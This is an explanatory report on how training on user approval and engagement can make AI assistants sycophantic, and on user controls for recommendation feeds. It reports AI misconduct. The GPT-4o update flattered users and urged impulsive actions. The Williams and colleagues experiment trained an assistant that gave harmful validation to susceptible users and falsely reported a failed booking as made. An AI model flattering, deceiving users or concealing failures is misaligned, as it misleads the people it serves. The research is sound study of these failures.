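| "Phone first" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

Once *w* exceeds about 0.67, training favours the encouraging answer, even though the quality scores and the users are the same. The developer has to choose *w*, as with the weights in a feed's ranking score.

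Developers also show people two answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each answer a score *r*. A common formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of people choose the encouraging answer, its score ends up about 0.4 higher. An assistant that always gives the highest-scoring answer would then encourage everybody, including the 40% who preferred the advice to phone first. Strong training on a reward model can therefore lead an assistant to give almost everyone the answer that a modest majority prefers.

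People who compare answers tend to favour agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which five assistants shifted their responses towards the user's stated view. Sharma and colleagues attributed this partly to human judgements that favoured agreeable responses.

A/B tests can also favour flattery. Suppose a developer tests five versions of an assistant that happen to differ in how much they flatter users, and releases the one with the most returning users. If flattery brings people back, the released version will tend to be one of the more flattering ones, even if training never rewarded approval. Over many updates, this could add up to a large increase in flattery.

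### Training for longer conversations at Chai

Chai is an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind Chai tried to make its chatbots more engaging. The company took its training labels from users' behavior, so it didn't need paid raters.

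The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply. They trained a small reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation after each reply. The chatbot, a language model they had trained further on novels, then wrote four replies to each message, and the user received the one the reward model scored highest. Users' reactions affected only which replies people saw, not the chatbot's weights.

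In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. This rule labels the last reply in every conversation a failure, even if it is a kind goodnight to someone going to bed. Irvine and colleagues got longer conversations when they treated the last two replies as failures. Training on these labels could lead a reward model to give higher scores to replies that put off the end of a conversation, but Irvine and colleagues don't report whether their model gave high scores to the farewell tactics that later researchers found on companion apps.

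In A/B tests that usually lasted 12 hours, the average conversation was about 50% longer with a reward model trained on 24 million examples than without one. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length.

A 30-day test compared three reward models with the original chatbot. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third predicted whether the user would do both. The retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 new users.

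| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the ranking of the other two is unclear. But a company that looked only at conversation length would have picked the version that kept the fewest users. The paper's abstract reports a length gain of up to 70%, far more than the month-long test found.

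Users' star ratings were less useful. About 84% of ratings were four stars, the maximum, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. A model trained to predict two or more stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than aiming for the best ones.

Irvine and colleagues also found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3.0%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6.1%. So a faster but worse chatbot could score higher on conversation length than a slower, better one.

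People open Chai for entertainment, so a longer conversation may be what they want. But the experiment didn't measure whether users were glad of the extra time. Retention is better evidence of that than conversation length, although people may also return out of habit or loneliness.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several of these routes. OpenAI had prepared separate changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

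OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the soup example, this is like lowering the weight on quality while raising *w*. OpenAI published neither the weights nor a test that isolated each change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

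OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. *Offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

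The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

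Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, add that users' tendency to return had counted in the update's favour. Engineers had narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the responses of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

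The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI's post-mortem says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts say that OpenAI released HH despite doubts among its experts.

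Users liked the model in the test but complained once everyone had it, which is harder to explain. They may enjoy praise in a single answer but tire of it over several days. Or most users may still have liked the model, and only a minority complained online. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the figures needed to distinguish between these explanations.

The March version that OpenAI restored in place of HH had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that version, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Comparing a new version with the last one can miss this kind of drift. If each update makes ChatGPT slightly more flattering, every A/B test shows a small difference, and nobody compares the latest version with the one from a year earlier.

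OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times, when asked about engagement in general, that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals and also watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." This argument is reasonable for a tool that people use for separate tasks, but it is weaker for someone who returns for reassurance, because that person may come back more often the less the reassurance resolves.

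OpenAI reduced sycophancy with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. In the company's own tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, compared with under 6% of GPT-5's, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending"). In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering, then faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Some users found the model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

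### When a few users reward something different

An average approval rate can also hide what happens to a small group. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 980 press thumbs up only for sound advice and 20 only for reassurance. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 approvals. One that gives the 20 reassurance instead gets all 1,000. In an A/B test, the second assistant would look slightly better, with 100% approval compared with 98%.

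Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether models learn this second strategy in training (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used one language model to play the users and give ratings, and repeatedly trained another on those ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful validation, the trained model gave those users harmful validation while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

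Training teaches the model which cues go with which kind of approval, and a user's messages or stored profile then supply those cues. In the main experiment, susceptible users' profiles described them as easily convinced or overdependent on the chatbot. The model also targeted susceptible users when their profiles did not call them gullible.

The assistant also learned to exploit what users couldn't see. In one task, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error. Simulated users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of making one, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

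Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the changes. When only 2% of users rewarded the behaviour, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce selective behaviour. It doesn't show how often commercial assistants behave this way, because the researchers designed the tasks so that harmful answers would earn approval, and no real person took part. Companies such as OpenAI also combine ratings with other signals. The results are most worrying for a company that relies on averages, since it would notice the problem only by examining conversations with the affected users.

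### What flattery does to people

Three recent experiments also studied how assistants affect people, but did not train any model on the participants' approval. The longest was a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of the participant's choice.

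Participants used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day on average, though individual averages ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes. Those who chatted longer ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more signs of compulsive use. These associations held after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

However, the researchers did not assign how much each participant used the chatbot. Someone whose month went badly may have turned to it more, so loneliness could have caused the heavier use. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as holidays, caused either change.

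The trial does provide randomised evidence about engagement. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Part of the difference may be the time it takes to speak and listen. The paper also reports that voice users did slightly better than text users on some outcomes after adjusting for minutes of use. But voice changed how long people chatted, so the adjustment undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed people at OpenAI, report that voice made no difference to the outcomes.

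### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied sycophancy directly. It divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Over three weeks, people in three of the groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with an assistant that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no assistant. The assistants all ran on the same model with different instructions.

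The table compares the affirming assistant with the neutral one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome over three weeks | Difference |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI for advice | −0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) |
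| Intellectual humility | 0.01 (not significant) |

People with the affirming assistant thus saw as much of their friends as before but enjoyed it slightly less than people with the neutral one, with an average satisfaction of 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the affirming assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance, but only as an exploratory measure. They had also built the discussion topics around questionable actions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the differences may be smaller in everyday use.

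Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, by 0.56 points, but this gap was 0.13 points with the affirming assistant. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the researchers did not vary the gap itself, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the difference in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested a rival explanation, that the affirming assistant made users blame the people they had quarrelled with, and found no such effect after one conversation.

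A shorter experiment measured 592 people's expectations immediately after a chat. Those who had talked to the affirming assistant thought it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations), and they felt less need to discuss the matter further (0.26). The second effect could matter more for the woman with the soup. If the assistant's enthusiasm satisfies her, she may not mention the plan to her sister, who knows the friend hates surprises.

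In the last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

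A developer who trained on these choices would therefore make the assistant more affirming. But 45.4% of participants chose one of the other two assistants, and participants chose after three exchanges. The neutral assistant was also less affirming than an ordinary one, because the researchers ran its answers through a second step that removed any leftover praise.

### Approval and the quality of the work

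Approval is easier to compare with results when someone wants help with a piece of writing than when they are discussing a personal dilemma, where feeling understood is a legitimate thing to want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made this comparison for writing help, using four versions of one model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

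The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

They then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In a second study, 198 people each drafted two emails, got feedback from the assistant at least twice and revised their drafts. One email complained to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and the other asked a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours.

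People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly in these ratings, so users penalized disagreement but did not measurably reward extra flattery. Their ratings also did not distinguish a model that was right 59.6% of the time under pressure from one that was right 8.7%, though participants had no particular reason to test the models' accuracy in this way.

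Participants who used the unpopular version expanded their emails more than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 with no information about which assistant had helped. The versions also did not differ in how often people changed their minds about the policy questions, although people who had talked to the accurate one were more likely to become less confident.

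Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could easily miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. All the long-run effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found were smaller than that. Writing a complaint about headphones is also a simple task, and most people may do it decently whatever feedback they get. A business plan with a serious flaw would be a harder test.

Some users run tests of this kind themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. One person proposed bad business ideas on purpose to see whether the assistant would object. Others compared its answers with those of rival assistants, or pretended to be a different person.

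Many posters disliked the flattery, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and said it helped them. The researchers searched for posts about sycophancy, so their sample is weak evidence of how common either view is. It does show that people who want quite different things use the same thumbs-up button. A model trained on their combined ratings may end up too flattering for someone testing a business idea and too critical for someone who needs comfort.

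### Could flattery pay without approval?

All the explanations so far involve a reward for agreement. In a theoretical model, Cheng and Reshidi show that sycophancy can arise without one, because users check some answers more often than others.

In the model, a company advertises how well its assistant performs on, say, graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about another subject doesn't know whether the assistant is equally reliable there. She judges this from its answer and, if she checks, from whether the answer is correct. The company wants her to believe that the assistant is as good as advertised.

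An honest assistant combines what the user already expects with its own evidence:

answer = expectation + β × (evidence − expectation)

Here β is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the evidence is more reliable. Suppose the woman expects her friend's recovery to take 10 weeks, and the assistant's evidence points to 20. An assistant as reliable as advertised, with β = 0.8, would answer 18 weeks. One that is less reliable on medical questions, with β = 0.5, should answer 15.

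A bold answer is therefore a sign of reliability, which gives the company behind the weaker assistant a reason to make it exaggerate. If the woman never checks the answers, the weaker assistant looks most like the better one when its answers vary as widely. The company achieves this by multiplying the difference between each answer and what she expects by √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26, so the assistant says 16.3 weeks instead of 15. This is the opposite of sycophancy, since it moves the answer further from what she believes.

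Checking limits the exaggeration, because she may find out how far the answer is from the truth. But Cheng and Reshidi prove that if she checks all answers equally often, some exaggeration always remains. With these numbers, the assistant would say about 15.5 weeks even if she checked every time.

The result changes if she checks surprising answers more often. A check tends to hurt the weaker assistant even when that assistant is honest, because its answers are further from the truth on average. With the values of β above, one check of an honest answer hurts its reputation, on average, as much as a fall in her confidence from 50% to 43%. If she would accept "about 11 weeks" without checking but would look up "15 weeks", the company can protect the assistant's reputation by moving some answers towards 10. If the chance that she checks rises steeply enough with surprise, every optimal policy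 is sycophantic for at least some answers.

The model also predicts that sycophancy varies by subject. It disappears as the assistant's reliability on a subject approaches the advertised level, because there is then little shortfall to hide. It also disappears as reliability approaches zero, because an honest answer would then already be close to what the user expects. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study in which models accepted a user's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This is consistent with sycophancy varying by subject, but it could also have other causes, such as training data containing more clear corrections of wrong arithmetic than of wrong legal claims.

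The paper's main weakness is that it assumes how users check answers instead of measuring it. Researchers could ask people what answer they expect, show them answers that differ from it by varying amounts, and record how often they open the sources. The model also assumes that the company knows how reliable its assistant is on each subject and designs its answers accordingly. No company is known to do this deliberately, but an A/B test on retention might favour the same behaviour if people abandon an assistant after catching it in a mistake and mostly look for mistakes in answers they dislike.

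If the theory is right, removing thumbs-up data from training would not eliminate sycophancy. Getting users to check agreeable answers as often as surprising ones would not be enough either, because in the model the assistant would then go back to exaggerating. The approval explanation has more direct evidence, including a product that became more sycophantic after an update, but both explanations can be true.

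### The loop that nobody has followed all the way round

These findings do not establish that approval and flattery reinforce each other over time. Such a loop would require users' reactions to change the assistant, the changed assistant to change the users, and the users' new reactions to change the next version. None of the studies described here follows all of these steps in the same people.

At Chai, users' reactions changed the replies, but the researchers did not measure whether the replies changed what users wanted. Williams and colleagues retrained their model repeatedly, but on simulated users. Ibrahim and colleagues followed real people for three weeks, but their assistants stayed the same throughout. Li and colleagues hypothesize that conversation tightens the feedback loop.

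The three-week study provides the best hint that users' reactions change. Participants' sense of being understood grew faster with the affirming assistant than with the neutral one, even though the software erased the chat history after every conversation. If feeling understood makes people press thumbs up, the same answers would earn more approval in the third week than in the first. But participants did not rate the conversations as increasingly helpful, so approval might not have risen either.

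A direct test would need several groups of users, each with its own copy of an assistant. For six months, half the copies would learn from their group's reactions while the others stayed fixed. At the start and the end, everyone would rate the same set of answers, some flattering and some critical. If the groups with adapting assistants came to prefer flattery more than the others did, and their assistants became more flattering in response, the test would show that the loop exists. Such a test would be expensive. It would also expose people to an assistant that researchers suspect of harming them, so the researchers would have to monitor participants closely and be ready to stop early.

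## Can users correct a system by telling it what they want?

The woman whose friend has recovered can tell her feed that she no longer wants posts about illness. Most large platforms now offer several ways to do this, from a button on a single post to a written request that a language model reads. These controls differ in how much of the feed they cover, how long they last, and whether they override what she does next or only count alongside it.

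### What each control changes

| Control | Scope | Duration | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" (Instagram) | The post's author, and similar posts | No stated end | Removes the author, demotes similar posts |
| Hidden words (Meta) | Suggested posts with chosen words or emojis | Until the user edits the list | Hides the posts |
| Snooze (Meta) | All suggested posts | 30 days | Hides the posts |
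| Manage Topics (TikTok) | Broad subjects | Until the user changes it | Shows more or less, never none |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram, Facebook) | Any topic the user names | Limited for topics added on Facebook | Counts alongside behaviour |
| Dear Algo (Threads) | Whatever the user asks for | Three days | Undisclosed |
| Reset (Instagram) | All recommendations | Relearning starts with the next interactions | Clears the old profile |

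The hidden-words list and the 30-day snooze, both described in Meta's *User Control*, are the controls whose effects are easiest to predict. A vegetarian who hides "steak" stops getting suggested posts with that word in the caption or hashtags, even if they used to spend a long time looking at such posts. The filter still misses pictures of steak posted without a caption.

The effect of "Not interested" is harder to predict because Instagram responds in two ways. It stops showing the user posts from that author and tries to demote similar content, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. If the woman presses the button on a patient's diary, she stops seeing that patient's posts, which she may have liked, while other people's diaries can still appear. Facebook's "Show Less" button lowers the ranking score of a post and similar posts, according to Meta AI's (2022) description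 of the button when it was new. For reels, the reduction is temporary, according to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today.

Your Algorithm shows people a list of the topics the system has inferred they are interested in and lets them add or remove entries. Instagram launched it for its Reels videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026, and Facebook followed in October, as Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* ("Facebook gives users more control over their algorithm"). Users can't interpret the embeddings that recommenders work with, but language models can now name a cluster of similar posts, for example "men's fashion", as Instagram explains in a text that Civic Tech Field Guide reposted.

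The labels are sometimes wrong. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter trying the tool added "snowboarding", and soon the first clip in Reels had that label but showed freestyle skiing. The reporter also tried to ask for fewer advertisements and got an error message.

Facebook's version accepts requests in the user's own words, and the company says the feed responds immediately (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). After someone presses "Not interested", Facebook may ask what exactly they disliked. That could help the woman by letting her explain that she objects to the subject, not the patient. A topic a user adds gets extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026).

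On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can begin a public post with "Dear Algo" and say what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says the request adjusts the feed for three days, and that other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Three days suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, but keeping a subject away for a month would take ten requests in a row. Someone who wanted to stop seeing posts about an illness would have to mention it in public each time.

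A reset is the broadest control. It would clear the woman's cooking videos along with those about the illness, and the feed would then start learning from her behaviour again.

### Asking for less, then watching

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), news recommender researcher Christoph Trattner starts from a case much like the woman's and asks what should happen when a user's instruction conflicts with their later behaviour.

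Suppose a man asks for fewer disaster videos, then a week later watches one about a flood to the end because his sister lives near the river. Suppose also that a typical disaster video scores 0.60 for him and the best alternative, a football clip, scores 0.50. The system treats his request as a signal and multiplies the scores of disaster videos by 0.6. Each disaster video he finishes adds 0.10 to the score based on his behaviour.

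| | Score from behaviour | Score with the request | Beats the football clip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.60 | – | Yes |
| After the request | 0.60 | 0.36 | No |
| After he finishes one | 0.70 | 0.42 | No |
| After he finishes three | 0.90 | 0.54 | Yes |
| After the request expires | 0.90 | – | Yes |

In this example, watching one flood video doesn't bring the subject back, but watching three does, even though his request is still in force, and he sees no notice of this. When the request expires, disaster videos rank higher than they did before he complained. A stronger multiplier would only postpone the subject's return, because enough viewing will outweigh a request with a fixed weight as long as the score from behaviour can keep growing.

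If the system instead treats the user's request for fewer disaster videos as a fixed rule, what he watches doesn't change the rule. It might cap disaster videos at one in every fifty. Even if he watched each one twice, the cap would stay the same until he removed it or it expired.

The fixed rule also has drawbacks. If he has become interested in flood defences, the feed will not detect the change. A rigid cap could also hold back a video about a flood in his own town. And the software still has to identify disaster videos, so a rule that nothing can override will preserve its mistakes, like the skiing clip filed under "snowboarding".

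The single view can't settle which treatment is right because, as Trattner points out, a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear or to check whether it is true. Trattner would choose the treatment based on the wording of the request. A pause or removal should hold for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while "show less" can stay adaptive, provided the platform tells users so. The request also shouldn't affect what the user has chosen elsewhere. A man who pauses recommended disaster videos may still want to follow his local newspaper and find its flood coverage through search.

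The platform could also ask him, after the third flood video, whether he still wants the limit. This would catch a real change of mind, but he is least likely to say yes right after a gripping video.

According to Trattner, Meta says that Facebook weighs users' instructions alongside existing signals. When Dear Algo launched, PPC Land noted that Meta had not disclosed how much a request counts relative to other signals, what happens when requests conflict, or what happens after the three days.

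Weighing users' requests against their behaviour has some merit. People often make requests in a moment of irritation, and a feed that obeyed every one for ever would slowly fill with exclusions nobody remembers making. But a company also has a financial reason to let behaviour override requests, because the man's flood videos keep him watching. That reason is weaker than it looks in some cases. When Facebook cut the scores of borderline-nudity videos for users who had been getting a lot of them, those users interacted slightly more.

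### Tests of the buttons

The best-known test is the Mozilla Foundation's 2022 study of YouTube, *Does This Button Work?* Over 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "stop recommending" button on YouTube's videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, except in a control group, where it sent nothing. Mozilla then used a model trained on human judgements of similarity to find later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos.

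Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of such recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, a dislike 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair description of the buttons' purpose, but somebody who presses "Not interested" on a war video probably wants to see fewer videos like it.

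The dummy button is the valuable part of the design because it provides a control group. Someone who complains about disaster videos in the week of an earthquake will see fewer of them a month later whether or not the button works. Without a control group, that drop could be mistaken for an effect of the button.

Liu, Wu and Resnick reached a very different figure in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic, and each account then used a single method to try to get rid of that topic. "Not interested" worked best and removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average. Neither the viewing nor the corrections had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

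Differences in method explain much of the gap between 11% and 88%. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on one topic, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they felt like it. The automated accounts also didn't relapse, whereas a person trying to clear flood videos might still finish one because their sister lives near the river. The 88% shows what the button can do for a perfectly consistent user, and Mozilla's figure is closer to what ordinary people got in 2022. Neither figure measures how Your Algorithm or Dear Algo performs now.

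Trattner wants tests that follow a correction over time to check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, whether "show less" makes it appear less often than in a suitable baseline, and whether people understand what replaces it. Mozilla's dummy button would provide the baseline. The automated accounts could add the missing case, in which a user relapses. A researcher can program one account to watch a single disaster video after its request and another to watch none, and then compare their feeds.

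### Feeds built from instructions

A system can avoid the conflict by ignoring behaviour. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), most of them at Princeton University, built such a system for Bluesky and describe it in *Bonsai*.

A user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags and searches, and two lists of topics to include or limit. The user can edit all of these. Bonsai then collects recent posts from the sources, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10 against the lists. Posts the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, and posts to "show less often" get 1 or 2. Posts the user never wants to see get 0, and Bonsai removes them. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order. The man could therefore have Bonsai either score the posts in his request low or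 remove them. He could see which he had chosen, and his viewing wouldn't change it.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in July and August 2025, with an interview before and after, and built 36 feeds. Seven annotators each judged 60 posts from two feeds against the users' written instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or better, 16% not relevant, and 7% as posts that Bonsai should have excluded. So even a rule with no exceptions lets some posts through, because the model has to recognise them first. These ratings don't measure whether the users were pleased with their feeds.

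For 15 of the 36 feeds, people asked for something to be filtered out. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics, but said Bonsai let them see colleagues' research posts without the political ones. Two others complained that asking X or Bluesky for less of something had changed nothing, but the participant who had muted 30 keywords thought "not interested" worked well on X.

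Some participants also felt freer to use the rest of the site. One participant no longer had to worry that liking or replying to something would bring more content like it. People who limit their clicks to influence a feed, as many did in the music-player experiment, could stop doing so if the feed responded only to their instructions.

Participants found it difficult to put their wishes into words. One wanted a feed that matched their sense of humour, which they found hard to describe. Another wanted fewer posts about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through the war. A behavioural feed might have picked up both preferences without either participant stating them. Several participants wanted to combine the two approaches, for example by pointing to posts they liked instead of describing them.

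Four participants kept refining their feeds and thought the upkeep was worth the effort. Five made only a few edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up or built another one. One of the six had asked for posts from local people. Bonsai had no data on where anyone lived, but it tried to fulfill the request anyway and didn't tell the participant that the data was missing.

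The study was small. All but one of the participants were academics, and all had volunteered to build feeds on a network that attracts people who like doing that. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Bonsai's feeds satisfied people more than ordinary ones would have. It does show that a feed can follow written instructions fairly well for a week or two, and that some enthusiasts still find the work too much.

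### How many people use the controls

Figures on actual use are scarce because platforms rarely publish them. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% said they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is a little under half of all participants. Most of them probably used it only occasionally.

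Fewer people seem to want to turn the whole system off. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people across six countries, about a fifth said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). That measures intention, and it is easy to intend to change a setting without doing it. About a quarter of participants in the X experiment had already chosen the chronological feed, but people who join a study about feeds may think about them more than most.

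Because few people use the controls, the default ranking is important. Suppose a control removes 88% of unwanted videos for the 5% of users who make the effort to use it. Across all users, that removes 4.4% of unwanted videos. Changing the default ranking to remove only 10% for everyone would remove more than twice as many. Trattner argues for better controls but accepts that they can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

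Low use of a control does not show that people are content, because they may not know about it, may doubt that it works, or may have tried it once and seen the same videos the next day. When Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting screen-time limits, 89% used them, which suggests that how people are introduced to a control matters as much as whether they want it.

Defenders of the new controls reply that effort was the main obstacle, and that letting users say what they want in their own words removes much of it. Trattner notes that "Keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" takes a few seconds to write but is awkward to express through menus. Bonsai supports this for the first step. A participant with long experience of building feeds said that five minutes produced something nearly finished that would otherwise have taken hours. Facebook's follow-up questions reduce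 the effort further because they appear when people are annoyed, without sending them to a settings page.

Natural language makes requests easier to write, but it does little to help users notice later that a request has lapsed or that the system misread it. The easier requests are to write, the more users need a short confirmation of what the system understood, what it will do and until when. Without one, users can find out whether a request worked only by watching their feed.

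### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to choose and change the ordering directly. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, for example a chronological feed of followed accounts.

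These articles guarantee users information and an alternative, but they don't guarantee that a request will last. The woman is entitled to leave the profiled feed, but according to Trattner she has no general right to a reset. Neither article sets a standard for how a feed must treat her request for less about illness if she later watches another diary.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer. They recommend that young people be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. A "Show Less" option that lowers a score only temporarily would be hard to reconcile with the recommendation on lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform meets its legal duties towards minors. Trattner would extend the principle of lasting effects to adults.

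On 8 September 2026, Australia's government released draft legislation for a "digital duty of care", including a scheme called *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, with or without personally recommended content. The scheme is for people over 16 (AsiaOne's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out*, 2026), since Australia already has a minimum age for social media. Fines could reach about A$109 million. The government released the proposal as a draft for targeted consultation, though Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, calls it a bill.

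A notification can tell people that a control exists, but many people close notifications without reading them, and somebody still has to choose a default feed for them. Pearlman reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people get algorithmic recommendations only if they ask for them. Lisa Harrison, a communication lecturer at Flinders University, doubts that many people will use the switch. In remarks carried by eNCA, Harrison adds that those who do will find that a feed of friends and creators "feels quieter than the one they left".

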